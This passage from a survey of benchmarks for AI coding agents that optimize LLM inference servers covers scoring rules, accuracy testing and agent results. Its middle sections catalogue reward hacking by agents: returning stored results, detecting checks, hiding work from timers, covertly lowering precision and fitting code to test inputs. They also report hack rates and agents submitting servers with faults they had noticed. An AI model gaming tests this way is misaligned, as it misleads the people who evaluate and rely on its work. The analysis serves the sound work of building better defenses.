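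Chen and colleagues calculated each task's share of the denominator for eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The ten worst tasks, which are only 2% of the benchmark, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. The single worst task made up between 6.3% and 33.6%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.225, despite a ratio of 0.00134 on one task. If it had matched the engineers on that task and its other results had stayed the same, it would have scored about 0.34. Ma and colleagues report that scores vary by less than 0.5% between measurements on the same machine, and infer that differences in rank reflect real differences in ability. But they got that figure by timing the same patches again, and each agent made only one attempt per task. A second attempt could easily add or remove a result near the floor.

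The two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently. To see how much of this difference comes from the scoring rule, Chen and colleagues recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with a floor of 0.5, so that a disastrous task is penalized only one unit more than a match.

| Submission | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | Rank with a floor of 0.5 | Median ratio to the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
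| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.497 |

Six of the eight ranks change, and 8 of the 28 pairs switch order. The new ranking differs from GSO's only in that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 swap places, so the two rankings now disagree on three pairs instead of nine. For these eight submissions, most of the disagreement between the leaderboards seems to come from how SWE-fficiency weights its worst results.

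Two other experiments in the audit support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues kept SWE-fficiency's task results but counted only patches that reached the reference, as GSO does. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order. When they instead applied SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to the available GSO results, the correlation fell to 0.24 and the rankings disagreed on 11 pairs.

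The median ratios also change what the official scores seem to mean. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the engineers on about half the tasks, although its official score of 0.155 sounds like 16% of their performance. SWE-fficiency's score suits a company that plans to merge patches without much review, since it might care most about rare disasters. Someone who tests every patch and discards the bad ones will learn more from the median or from the share of tasks on which the agent matched the engineers.

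Chen and colleagues recommend that benchmarks show each task's weight in the score and identify the tasks whose reference gain holds up across machines. With little extra work, a serving benchmark could also publish all three times, B, R and A, for every attempt, so that readers could apply whichever rule fits their purpose.

### Tasks that some submission already matches

Chen and colleagues ended the audit by checking how many tasks remain out of reach. For each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed every replay, they found the best result among ten public submissions. At least one submission matched or beat the reference patch on 384 tasks (85.3%). Every task had at least one patch that passed the tests, and on 449 tasks a passing patch was faster than the baseline.

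On most of the other 66 tasks, the best patch came close to the reference's speed. The median was 85.3% of that speed across the nine GSO tasks and 87.9% across the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks. On nine of the SWE-fficiency tasks, the best patch ran at less than half the reference's speed.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort the engineers' reference patches and the best public patches by type of optimization, such as a better algorithm or better use of memory. In 32 of the 66 cases, the best public patch used the same type of optimization as the reference patch but was slower. In 11 cases, a patch of a different type reached 90 to 100% of the reference speed. Choosing the wrong strategy explains only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents often find a useful idea and stop before they have applied it thoroughly. The 11 near-matches are also a reason for caution about ISO-Bench's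 judge, because a patch can differ substantially from the engineers' and be nearly as fast.

These figures overstate how well agents perform. No single submission solved 384 tasks, and getting that result in practice would mean running ten agents and timing all their patches. Picking the fastest of ten also favors lucky measurements. If ten patches were equally fast and each measurement had 3% noise, the one that measured fastest would look about 4.6% faster than it really was, enough to turn some near-misses into matches.

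Even so, a benchmark that gives its top score for matching the engineers can measure little further improvement on these tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest stronger reference targets. A builder could replace the engineers' patch with the fastest correct patch so far, after timing it again in case the first result was lucky. Every earlier submission would then need a new score, which is straightforward if the builder has kept the patches and can run them on the same type of machine.

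## Faster patches that give wrong answers or evade the test

Timing a server measures how quickly it answers, but not whether the answers are right. A patch can match the engineers' speed by skipping work that the answers depend on. This can happen because the agent introduces a bug, trades some quality for speed (for example, by calculating with less precise numbers), or engages in reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving the server.

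A grader should reject a patch with a serious bug or a hack. Better tests during the attempt might have helped the agent find a bug, whereas a hack is a reason to recheck the agent's other results too. Some operators may want a patch that trades quality for speed, provided they know about the trade.

### Lower precision and the kinds of hacking

Many operators accept lower precision because the loss in quality is small, but it is a problem for a benchmark when only one side of the comparison uses it. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven models on the GPU kernels of KernelBench. The original test timed PyTorch with full 32-bit multiplication, so a generated kernel could look like a large improvement by using TF32, a faster format that keeps fewer digits. PyTorch can use TF32 too, with a one-line setting. When the baseline used TF32 and the correctness tests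 were stricter, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the fall came from the new baseline. A serving benchmark can avoid this by running the baseline and the patch in the same number format, unless the task invites a change of format.

Lin and colleagues cataloged the hacks that agents use in tests of GPU kernels. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, another kernel benchmark, summarize the catalog in three groups:

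- The code moves work to a place that the timer doesn't cover.
- The code returns stored results, or works properly only when it detects a check.
- The code interferes with the timing or comparison tools, or silently lowers precision.

Shetty and Jain (2025) found that agents working on GSO's tasks also fitted their code to the test inputs and deleted features to make programs look faster.

Lower precision is also on this list. An agent that openly proposes it is offering a trade-off, but an agent that covertly uses it when the rules forbid it is hacking. ISO-Bench's instructions rule it out by requiring outputs to stay identical.

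### The Bamba-9B patch

ISO-Bench includes an example of a fast patch that broke a model. The task came from vLLM commit fe66b347, which speeds up a layer used by Mamba models. The layer updates a running summary of the text that these models carry from token to token. The test model was Bamba-9B, and the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a modified version of TRAE-Agent, ByteDance's open-source scaffold.

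Before its main calculation, the layer stretches several arrays to matching shapes. The original code gives the first dimension as −1, which tells PyTorch to keep whatever size the array already has. The agent replaced this with a fixed size that it derived from the model's settings:

```
before:  A.expand(-1, head_dim, state_size)
after:   A.expand(heads_per_gpu, head_dim, state_size)
```

The patched server ran without errors and matched the speed of the engineers' version. Nangia and colleagues then tested it with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program that scores a language model's answers to sets of questions. The share of correct answers fell from 32% with the original code to 0% with the agent's patch.

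Nangia and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy to the fixed size, which they say corrupts the model's calculations when an array's real size differs. That explanation is probably incomplete, because PyTorch's `expand` normally raises an error if asked to change a dimension larger than one. The paper shortens some expressions in the patch, so the damage may come from a part it leaves out.

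They discuss the case under reward hacking, but nothing in the printed patch targets the test. Its comments describe ordinary tidying, such as rewriting an expression "for clarity", so an accidental bug seems more likely.

Nangia and colleagues ran accuracy tests on all 100 attempts that matched or beat the engineers' speed. For the 85 that also changed the right part of the code, accuracy stayed within the allowed range. They don't say how wide that range was, so it is unclear how small an accuracy loss the tests would have caught.

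### Why identical output is a hard standard

ISO-Bench tells agents to keep outputs identical but grades them on accuracy within a tolerance. The looser standard is reasonable, because even an unchanged server may not give the same output twice.

The reason is rounding. Servers often work in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The order of addition then changes the result:

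(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes real differences far smaller than this, but the order still matters.

A new kernel may change the order of additions by splitting a long sum into different pieces. The same kernel may use one tile size for a batch of 8 requests and another for a batch of 64, so the numbers computed for one request can depend on how many others run in the same step, which depends on when requests arrive. Some kernels also add partial results in whatever order the GPU finishes them, so the same input can give slightly different results on each run.

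Most of these differences disappear when the model picks its next token. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer builds on the new choice. Two correct answers may therefore be worded differently, and a grader that compared the texts would reject harmless patches.

Comparing a kernel's raw numbers within a small tolerance has the opposite weakness. Huang and colleagues describe a generated kernel for mixture-of-experts models with LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that customize a model. The kernel added terms in an unpredictable order and rounded them differently from the engineers' kernel. It passed all the unit tests, which each run one piece of code on its own. In the complete model, the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of decode steps, and accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

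Huang and colleagues argue that no tolerance set for the kernel alone could have determined whether its error was acceptable. The acceptable error depends on how many layers use the kernel, how long the answers are and what number format the server uses. A grader therefore has to run the whole model on questions with known answers.

### How large a loss can hide in an accuracy test

A set of questions is also a noisy instrument. Suppose a model answers 32% of questions correctly, as Bamba-9B did, and the test has 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set. If the outcome of each question is partly a matter of chance, the standard error of the score is

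√(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 1,319) = 1.28 percentage points.

The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.82 points. Scores from two equally accurate servers will therefore differ by less than about 3.6 points 95% of the time. A fall from 32% to 0% is obvious, but a real loss of two points could easily look like chance. Detecting a one-point loss with 80% probability from independent runs would take about 34,000 questions.

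Comparing the answers question by question does much better. Both versions get the same questions with randomness turned off, and the grader counts only the questions on which one version is right and the other wrong. If there are D of these among N questions, and the patch does no real harm, chance alone should keep the difference in scores within about

±1.96 × √D ÷ N.

| Questions whose result changes | Difference that chance can explain |
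|---|---|
| 66 (5%) | ±1.2 points |
| 264 (20%) | ±2.4 points |
| 574 (44%, as with two independent runs) | ±3.6 points |

Suppose a patch turns 46 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The score falls by 26 questions, or 2.0 points, which would be within the noise between independent runs. But if the patch were harmless, the 66 changed answers should split about evenly between gains and losses. The gap of 26 is 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a real loss.

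The grader should also run the baseline twice to see how many answers change without any patch. Even a good comparison tests only the code that its questions trigger, so a patch to the handling of very long prompts needs questions with very long prompts. If the test tolerates a one-point drop in the model's score, ten successive patches could each pass and together lower the score by ten points.

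RealisticTritonBench has 31 tasks from merged pull requests in PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. Huang and colleagues tested five models, and on average 43% of their attempts passed every unit test. Of the kernels that passed, only 47.65% preserved the accuracy of the whole model that used them. The rest may include harmless kernels, because the rule was that accuracy must not degrade, with no stated allowance for noise. A harmless kernel whose score varied by chance would fall below the reference about half the time. The 47.65% figure also comes from at most 15 kernels per tested model. The LoRA kernel is better evidence that unit tests can miss a real loss, because Huang and colleagues traced how its errors arose.

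### End-to-end serving tests

Some bugs appear only when a real server handles real requests. Each end-to-end test in SWE-Serve starts a separate server process with a real model, uses no simulated parts, and checks the results through the server's public interface. Nineteen of the 53 tasks have such tests, for a total of 276. Of these, 242 come from SGLang's repository, some with adaptations.

Williams and colleagues used these end-to-end tests to measure how many faulty patches the other tests would have let through. They scored 627 patches, from three attempts by each of 11 models at each of the 19 tasks. The pass rate was 69.4% without the end-to-end tests and 45.9% with them. So 147 patches, a third of those that passed the other tests, failed on a live server.

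The pass rate rose for every model, by 3.5 to 45.6 percentage points. One task asked agents to make SGLang serve a Gemma 4 model that routes each token to 8 of its 128 experts. Sixteen of the 33 patches passed all the other tests but failed when the grader loaded the official model and sent it text and images.

Removing any tests can only raise a pass rate, so Williams and colleagues also ran a control. On 12 tasks with enough tests of both types, they removed either 38 end-to-end tests or 38 others at random, and repeated this 10,000 times. On average, removing the end-to-end tests let through 16.1 more patches, while removing the others let through 8.0 more. End-to-end tests therefore seem to catch more bugs per test, but the difference is 2.1 points of pass rate, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.3. The evidence that they are better than an equal number of other tests is weaker than the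 23-point gap suggests, though the gap does show how many faulty patches a grader would have accepted without them.

None of the 19 tasks has a speed requirement. A small performance patch like the one from commit 98f47f2a may break a server less often than a new feature. But performance patches often touch caching and scheduling, where errors can depend on earlier or simultaneous requests. On SWE-Serve's GPU tasks, pass rates were 20.8 points lower when the tests covered information kept between operations, and 29.0 points lower when they covered overlapping operations, though the tasks compared may differ in other ways too. Still, a correctness test that sends one prompt at a time to a fresh server would miss errors that depend on earlier or simultaneous requests.

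### How often agents hack

Shetty and Jain give the highest estimate. They built HackDetector for GSO after seeing more and more patches that gamed its tests. GPT-5 receives the agent's patch, the engineers' patch, the relevant tests and written criteria for what counts as a real improvement. It judges the agent's patch several times, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

HackDetector classed an average of 30% of attempts by leading models of 2025 as hacks. The correctness tests caught some of them, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For OpenAI's o3, up to 30% of attempts were hacks that passed. Fewer hacks passed as the required speedup rose, and GSO's requirement that patches reach 95% of the engineers' performance removed many. The share of hacks among GSO's official successes could therefore be quite different from 18%.

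Lin and colleagues ran into this problem while building SOL-ExecBench. They used an automated system to produce baseline kernels for all 235 problems, and 14.5% of its submissions were flagged as hacks. An optimizer had also found ambiguities in some problem definitions that allowed large gains without a faster kernel, so the researchers dropped those problems.

In PERFOPT-Bench, Cui and colleagues tested seven agents on 12 C programs. Some speedups were far too large for ordinary optimization, so an expert inspected how the agents had achieved them. The audit found seven cases, with speedups as high as 492.8x. In four of them, the program produced the expected answers without doing the intended work. Six cases involved GPT-5.5 and one involved Kimi K2.6, but the audit was too limited to compare models.

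| Benchmark | How the researchers found the cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | Majority verdict of a GPT-5 judge | 30% of attempts |
| SOL-ExecBench | Flags on an automated optimizer's submissions | 14.5% of submissions |
| KernelBench-Verified | Tests on hidden inputs | 11.6% of problems affected |
| PERFOPT-Bench | Expert review of extreme speedups | 7 of 84 results |

These rates are not comparable, because they count different things and every method misses some hacks. PERFOPT-Bench's audit started from suspicious speedups, so it would probably have missed a shortcut that gave a believable 1.3x speedup. Tests on hidden inputs can instead overcount hacks, because a kernel may fail them through an unintentional bug. None of the four benchmarks is built around inference servers, so the rate for serving tasks is unknown. The figures still suggest that a serving benchmark needs defenses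 against hacks.

### Hidden workloads

The most direct defense against code fitted to the test is to grade it on inputs that the agent hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues reran each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. One kernel by GPT-5.5 was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The kernel simply returned its input, so it passed that test with a speedup of 374 but failed on negative inputs.

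Zhang and colleagues vary the input values but keep the array shapes, because they consider it legitimate to tune a kernel for particular shapes. They time each kernel only on the original inputs, so a kernel could be correct on all four sets of inputs but fast only on the set its author knew.

A serving benchmark could include a hidden workload that keeps the model and the general type of traffic but changes the prompts, arrival times and answer lengths. It should time this workload as well as check the answers. The task description also has to state how widely the gain should hold, because an operator with predictable traffic may have good reason to tune a server for it. Cui and colleagues say that the line between tuning and hacking in their own tasks depended on what the benchmark was meant to measure.

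To deal with the seven cases, the researchers tightened the task rules and ran the agents again. The new instructions banned specific shortcuts and warned that the final evaluation might use a different benchmark program. Six cases ended with valid results, at speedups from 1.0 to 13.1, and the researchers discarded the seventh. Some of these agents could evidently achieve large gains without shortcuts.

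Hidden workloads need replacing from time to time. Once researchers publish them, as Zhang and colleagues did with their variations, later models can learn them during training.

### Timing outside the agent's reach

An agent that edits a server can also affect a timer inside it. RealisticTritonBench measures TTFT and TPOT from a separate client program, which starts its clock when it sends a request and stops it when the response arrives. Huang and colleagues argue that this defeats attempts to move work out of the timed interval, because the client has to wait for any work the answer depends on, and the accuracy test should catch the error if the server sends the answer too early.

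The argument is convincing for that type of hack, but they don't report testing it with deliberate attacks. The argument also holds only if the patched code can't reach the client. Two programs on one machine may have access to the same files, so running them as separate processes is not enough. In ISO-Bench, the repository the agent edits also contains the performance benchmark. A grader should therefore run the benchmark from a clean copy, ideally on another machine fast enough to generate the load.

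Timing responses with an outside clock won't expose a server that has stored the answers to a known set of prompts, because its responses would be both fast and correct. Fresh prompts are better protection against this. SOL-ExecBench takes further precautions for kernels, such as clearing the GPU's cache, running each submission in an isolated process and scanning the code for common tricks.

### Accuracy runs on the whole model

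Accuracy runs like the one that caught the Bamba-9B patch are hard to pass with stale or invented results, because each step of the model depends on the ones before it. The noise described above is their main weakness against unintentional errors. They are also vulnerable to hacks because accuracy and speed are usually measured in separate runs. A server that could detect which run was under way might compute correctly during the accuracy run and take inaccurate shortcuts during the speed run.

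A grader can make this harder by mixing questions with known answers into the timed traffic and checking the answers afterwards. Speed tests often make the server ignore the model's signal to stop, so the grader would check only the text before that signal. Some loss of quality could still go undetected, since a speed test of a few hundred requests can include far fewer questions than a full accuracy run.

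### Language-model judges

Tests can check only what their writers thought of, but a judge that reads the patch can detect a deleted feature or a special case for the benchmark even if every test passes. Taking the majority of HackDetector's five verdicts removes some random errors. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the same model reads the same patch each time, so it may make the same mistake in all five.

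Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand and used them to improve the detection system. This helps reduce false positives but gives little information about the hacks the system missed. They don't publish the rate of either error.

Human review has limits too. Only one performance expert reviewed the suspicious cases in PERFOPT-Bench, and Cui and colleagues accept that some borderline decisions are open to interpretation. A practical arrangement is for people to read the patches the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it clears. If reviewers read 50 cleared patches and found no hacks, the true rate among cleared patches could still be as high as 6%.

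## What coding agents have scored on these tasks

ISO-Bench's scores are the most direct evidence of how agents do on performance commits from inference servers, but they are early results. Nangia and colleagues published them in February 2026 and tested models from 2025. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex CLI ran GPT-5, and a modified TRAE-Agent ran each of the two models separately. Every agent attempted each of the 54 tasks once.

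The table counts True Successes, the attempts that changed the right code and roughly matched or beat the engineers' speed.

| Agent | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) | All 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 18 (46.2%) | 4 (26.7%) | 22 (41%) |
| TRAE (Sonnet 4.5) | 11 (28.2%) | 12 (80.0%) | 23 (43%) |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 8 (20.5%) | 12 (80.0%) | 20 (37%) |
| TRAE (GPT-5) | 7 (17.9%) | 13 (86.7%) | 20 (37%) |

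The totals in the last column are almost equal. The large differences appear only within each engine.

### Attempts that found the right code and fell short

On vLLM, agents edited the right area in 126 of 156 attempts but reached a competitive speed in only 44 of those. Nangia and colleagues attribute the other 82 to poor execution, though some of those patches may have sped up the server, but less than the engineers' changes did.

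A clearer example among the published failures involves a prefix-caching problem. The engineers had fixed it by keeping a small record of the cache blocks in each batch and marking them as computed once the server had scheduled the batch. The agent wrote a 153-line patch that edited test files and rewrote parts of the memory allocator, and the patched code did not run.

Nangia and colleagues also tried three open-weight models in TRAE-Agent, and none produced a working optimization. MiniMax-M2.1 wrote 2,412 times that it needed to use its tools but never used one. GPT-OSS-120B tried to write its own substitutes for PyTorch and other libraries. GLM-4.7 made valid edits, but misread an error message indicating that its patch was already in place and ran out of steps before submitting. These models failed at operating the scaffold, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could optimize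 a server.

### Whether the rankings flip

Claude Code came first on vLLM and last on SGLang, and TRAE with GPT-5 did the reverse. Nangia and colleagues take this as evidence that performance on one codebase doesn't carry over to another.

Fifteen tasks are few for such a claim. An agent that succeeds on 12 of 15 has a 95% interval of about 55 to 93% for its underlying success rate, and 13 of 15 gives 62 to 96%. The SGLang results therefore can't reliably rank the top three agents, and the same three agents' vLLM scores are also too close to separate them.

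Claude Code's result is harder to attribute to chance. Its 4 successes out of 15 give an interval of 11 to 52%, and two equally good agents would show a gap as large as 4 against 12 only about 1% of the time. Its 18 to 7 lead over TRAE with GPT-5 on vLLM is about as unlikely. The data therefore support a narrower claim, that one of the four agents did unusually well on one engine and unusually badly on the other.

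It is unclear why it did so. Nangia and colleagues point out that Claude Code rarely used the engineers' approach, and that departing from it worked on vLLM but hurt its results on SGLang. Many of the SGLang reference patches may also have had small gains. A cautious edit would then count as matching the engineers, while an ambitious one would have more chances to break something. A fault in how Claude Code was set up for SGLang could also have spoiled several tasks at once. If so, the 15 results are not independent and the 1% figure is too low. Repeating the 15 tasks would take at most 30 GPU-hours per agent and would show whether the gap persists.

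### One model in two scaffolds

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in both Claude Code and TRAE-Agent, so the two scaffolds can be compared on the same model. On vLLM, it scored 18 in Claude Code and 11 in TRAE-Agent, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. On SGLang, it scored 4 in Claude Code and 12 in TRAE-Agent. Nangia and colleagues conclude that scaffolding matters as much as the model.

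A second pair of agents in the same experiment showed no overall difference between scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 8 on vLLM and 12 on SGLang in Codex CLI, and 7 and 13 in TRAE-Agent, for a total of 20 in each. The evidence for a large scaffold effect therefore comes from one pair of agents, and mostly from 15 tasks.

In SWE-Serve, a larger comparison with newer models, Williams and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol three times through all 53 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that offers only a command line. Each model passed 75.5% of its attempts. In their makers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 73.6% with Codex and Claude Opus 5 passed 69.8% with Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 had the larger gap between scaffolds, 9 attempts out of 159, which variation between runs could explain. The makers' scaffolds finished sooner but cost more. For strong models on this kind of work, an elaborate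 scaffold seems to make little difference to the pass rate.

### Newer models on SWE-Serve and GSO

ISO-Bench's published results stop at models from 2025, so results for newer models have to come from other benchmarks. On SWE-Serve, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had the highest pass rate, 75%. Four models followed at 64%, and Inkling S had the lowest pass rate of the 11 models, 35%. Price was a poor predictor of pass rate among the mid-ranked models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 both passed 64%, but GPT-5.6 Luna cost an average of $0.95 per task and Kimi K3 cost $7.24.

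Results vary between attempts even for the top scorers. Claude Opus 5 solved 81% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 70% in all three.

Averaged over the 11 models, the "kernels, quantization, and performance" family had the highest pass rate of the six task families, at 74.6%. The lowest was 42.9%, for adding support for new models and hardware backends. Only three of the eight tasks in the performance family have a speed requirement, so its pass rate is not a success rate for optimization. The pass rate on those three tasks could be anywhere from 32%, if agents always passed the other five, to 100%, if they passed the other five 59% of the time.

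GPT-5.6 Sol passed all eight tasks in all three runs, so it met all three speed requirements each time. This shows that a mid-2026 model can reliably deliver a required speedup in SGLang on a few tasks. Because the requirements are pass/fail, the result doesn't show how fast Sol's patches are compared with the engineers'.

GSO grades every task on speed, but its tasks cover general software rather than inference servers specifically. When it appeared in May 2025, agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of its tasks. According to the project's winter 2025 update, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, with Gemini 3 Pro second. The project's developers observed that the newer models explored more, started earlier and tested their changes in shorter cycles.

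The 25% score is no longer the highest. In the July 2026 audit by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rank above Claude Opus 4.5 on GSO, and on most tasks at least one public submission matches the engineers. The GSO leaderboard now also has a hack-adjusted score based on HackDetector, so scores from different dates are comparable only if all are adjusted or all are unadjusted.

### Tuning a whole server

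The two-hour server-tuning test in *InferenceBench*, published in July 2026, used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and let the agent choose the engine. Each of the 15 agent configurations made three runs in each of four scenarios. The table gives speedups over a naive PyTorch server, and the overall figure is the geometric mean of the speedups in the four scenarios.

| Server | Overall | TTFT | TPOT | Throughput | All three combined |
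|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 |
| Automated search over vLLM settings | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 |

Overall, the search beat the best agent by 43%. It tries some settings, uses the results to predict which others will work well, and tries those. It starts with no information about inference servers except the list of settings it may vary. Even random guessing from the same list reached 10.20.

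The agents lost despite knowing about relevant optimizations. They mentioned quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, in 96% of runs, and chunked prefill, which spreads a long prompt over several steps, in 97%. But the median run launched vLLM with only one distinct set of non-default options in two hours, and 31% of runs launched none. When agents restarted the server, they reused the previous options 81% of the time, usually to recover from a crash.

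The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers gave the search its list of settings, whereas an agent had to decide what to vary and get a server working. An agent could also end with a broken server, which counted as a speedup of 1. Of the 180 runs, 63 failed this way or broke the benchmark's rules on accuracy or cheating. Eight of the 15 agents finished below default vLLM overall.

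To tell whether agents had poor ideas or lost good ones, the researchers rescored each run by the best valid server the agent had measured at any point. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 3.89 to 7.77. Under this scoring, the best agents beat the best search result on both TTFT (7.84 to 5.06) and TPOT (18.07 to 15.23). Agents had found faster configurations and then overwritten or broken them.

More explicit instructions prevented much of this. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, log every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 5 to 11 valid runs out of 12, and its overall speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61, above the best agent in the main results. GPT-5.4, which was already reliable, improved only from 5.08 to 5.51. More time did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 2.96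 with two hours and 2.81 with eight.

Throughput is an exception to the overall ordering. Default vLLM beat every agent, and the search over vLLM's settings did no better than the defaults, probably because vLLM's developers chose defaults that suit heavy traffic. A search that could also switch engines reached 89.00, so a faster server was possible. Where the settings are already good, further gains have to come from a different engine or from better code. Tasks made from performance commits test whether agents can write better code.

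### Building a server from scratch

Agents have also written entire inference servers. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans the next optimization, a second implements it, a third checks correctness and a fourth measures speed. By default, the agents start with an empty repository, a slow but accurate reference program, and the user's tests of accuracy and speed.

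On the standard task of serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, the generated server took 60 rounds to match vLLM's throughput and come within 5% of its time to first token. That is impressive for new code, but it doesn't improve on vLLM, which is already publicly available.

The gains were larger in less common settings. For code editing, where most of the output repeats the input, the agents built a server that was 5.95 times faster because it accepts a prediction of the answer and skips most decode steps. Image generation on a MacBook, using a model that vLLM doesn't support, was 6.27 times faster. The mainstream engines lacked the necessary feature in both cases, so the agents were adding missing features rather than outdoing engineers who had worked on the same problem.

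The closest case to commit-based tasks is a test with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four AMD chips, measured by goodput, the throughput that stays within latency limits. VibeServe's new server had 2.33 times the goodput of a version of SGLang that Kamahori and colleagues had adapted and tuned for the chips. They also had VibeServe optimize SGLang itself for the same length of time, and the new server had 1.37 times the goodput of the optimized SGLang. These ratios imply that the agents raised the tuned SGLang's goodput by a factor of about 1.7.

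Kamahori and colleagues evaluated their own system, chose the scenarios, and adapted the competing software. Their results show what agents can achieve in favorable conditions and need independent confirmation.

Some support comes from Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ServerBench*, who tested 11 recent models on a similar job. Each agent got a minimal server, no internet access and eight hours. The workload replays recorded sessions of coding agents, in which each request waits for the answers it depends on. The score is

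(value of tokens delivered within the latency limits) ÷ (cost of the GPU time),

with tokens valued at fixed prices. A server that delivers $3.65 worth of tokens for $0.83 of GPU time scores 4.40. The agent also decides how many sessions the server handles at once.

| Model served | Best existing engine | Best agent | Ratio | Agents with a verified server | Agents that beat the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
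| Gemma E4B, one L40 GPU | vLLM, 0.61 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.97 | 4.87 | 9 of 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, two L40s | SGLang, 1.62 | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.40 | 2.71 | 7 of 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, two L40s | vLLM, 1.47 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2.64 | 1.80 | 6 of 11 | 3 |

These ratios aren't comparable to those from *InferenceBench*, because nobody ran an automated search over the engines' settings here. SGLang used its recommended configuration for each model, and the engines ran at a fixed number of sessions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from tuning that an engineer could also have done with vLLM. The agents' servers also handle only one model and one kind of traffic, while vLLM supports hundreds of models. One of the 13 wins, GPT-6 Astra's 1.48 against 1.47, is too small to count.

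Part of the best result came from the choice of load. Claude Sonnet 5.5's server for Gemma scored 1.30 with two sessions at once and 2.97 with 32, using the same code. Still, 1.30 is twice vLLM's score, so the server itself was good for this workload. At 36 sessions it delivered more tokens, but more of those tokens missed the latency limits, and the agent settled on 32.

### Finding, implementing and verifying an optimization

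An agent that improves a server has to find what is slow, write a change that fixes it, and check that the result is both faster and correct. The evidence that agents can find what is slow has become much stronger since ISO-Bench. *ServerBench* gave agents no hint about where the bottleneck was, and the best of them still produced servers that beat vLLM and SGLang. However, they were diagnosing code they had largely written themselves. Finding a bottleneck in vLLM's large codebase without a hint is a different problem, and VibeServe's work on SGLang is only a single case.

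Writing the change is harder when it involves several parts of the server. Williams and colleagues sorted SWE-Serve's tasks by how many of four areas their tests cover: handling requests, scheduling, running the model, and managing memory. The average pass rate was 69.0% for tasks in one area and 47.7% for tasks in two or more. Among the failed attempts that produced test results, 65% passed some of the tests for new behavior and broke nothing that had worked before. Hardly any of these tasks are about speed, but redesigning a scheduler or a cache for speed would also require coordinated changes to several parts of the server.

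Agents are least reliable at checking their own work. A third of the runs in *ServerBench* ended without a verified server, even though the agents had eight hours and their own measurement tools. Zhong and colleagues found that agents relied on short or isolated tests, which missed stalls in long conversations and crashes caused by one request affecting another. Some agents submitted servers with faults they had already noticed. The Bamba-9B patch and the SWE-Serve patches that failed on a live server are earlier examples of this weakness.

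Poor tests can also lead an agent to reject a good idea. One agent in *ServerBench* tried an optimization on random text, saw no benefit and dropped it. The benefit was clear when Zhong and colleagues examined the same technique with replies from the real workload. Another agent had tested it with such replies and kept it.

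## How closely the tasks resemble serving-efficiency work inside AI labs

AI labs pay for very large inference fleets, so an agent that made their servers faster could save them a lot of money. Whether a good score on ISO-Bench or SWE-Serve is evidence of that ability depends on how closely the tasks resemble the work of the labs' own performance engineers, and outsiders see little of that work. Two of the more detailed accounts are from 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published figures for its serving fleet and Anthropic explained three bugs that had degraded its models' answers. Neither account is representative of ordinary work, because DeepSeek was presenting a success and Anthropic was explaining a failure.

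### DeepSeek's fleet of about 1,800 GPUs

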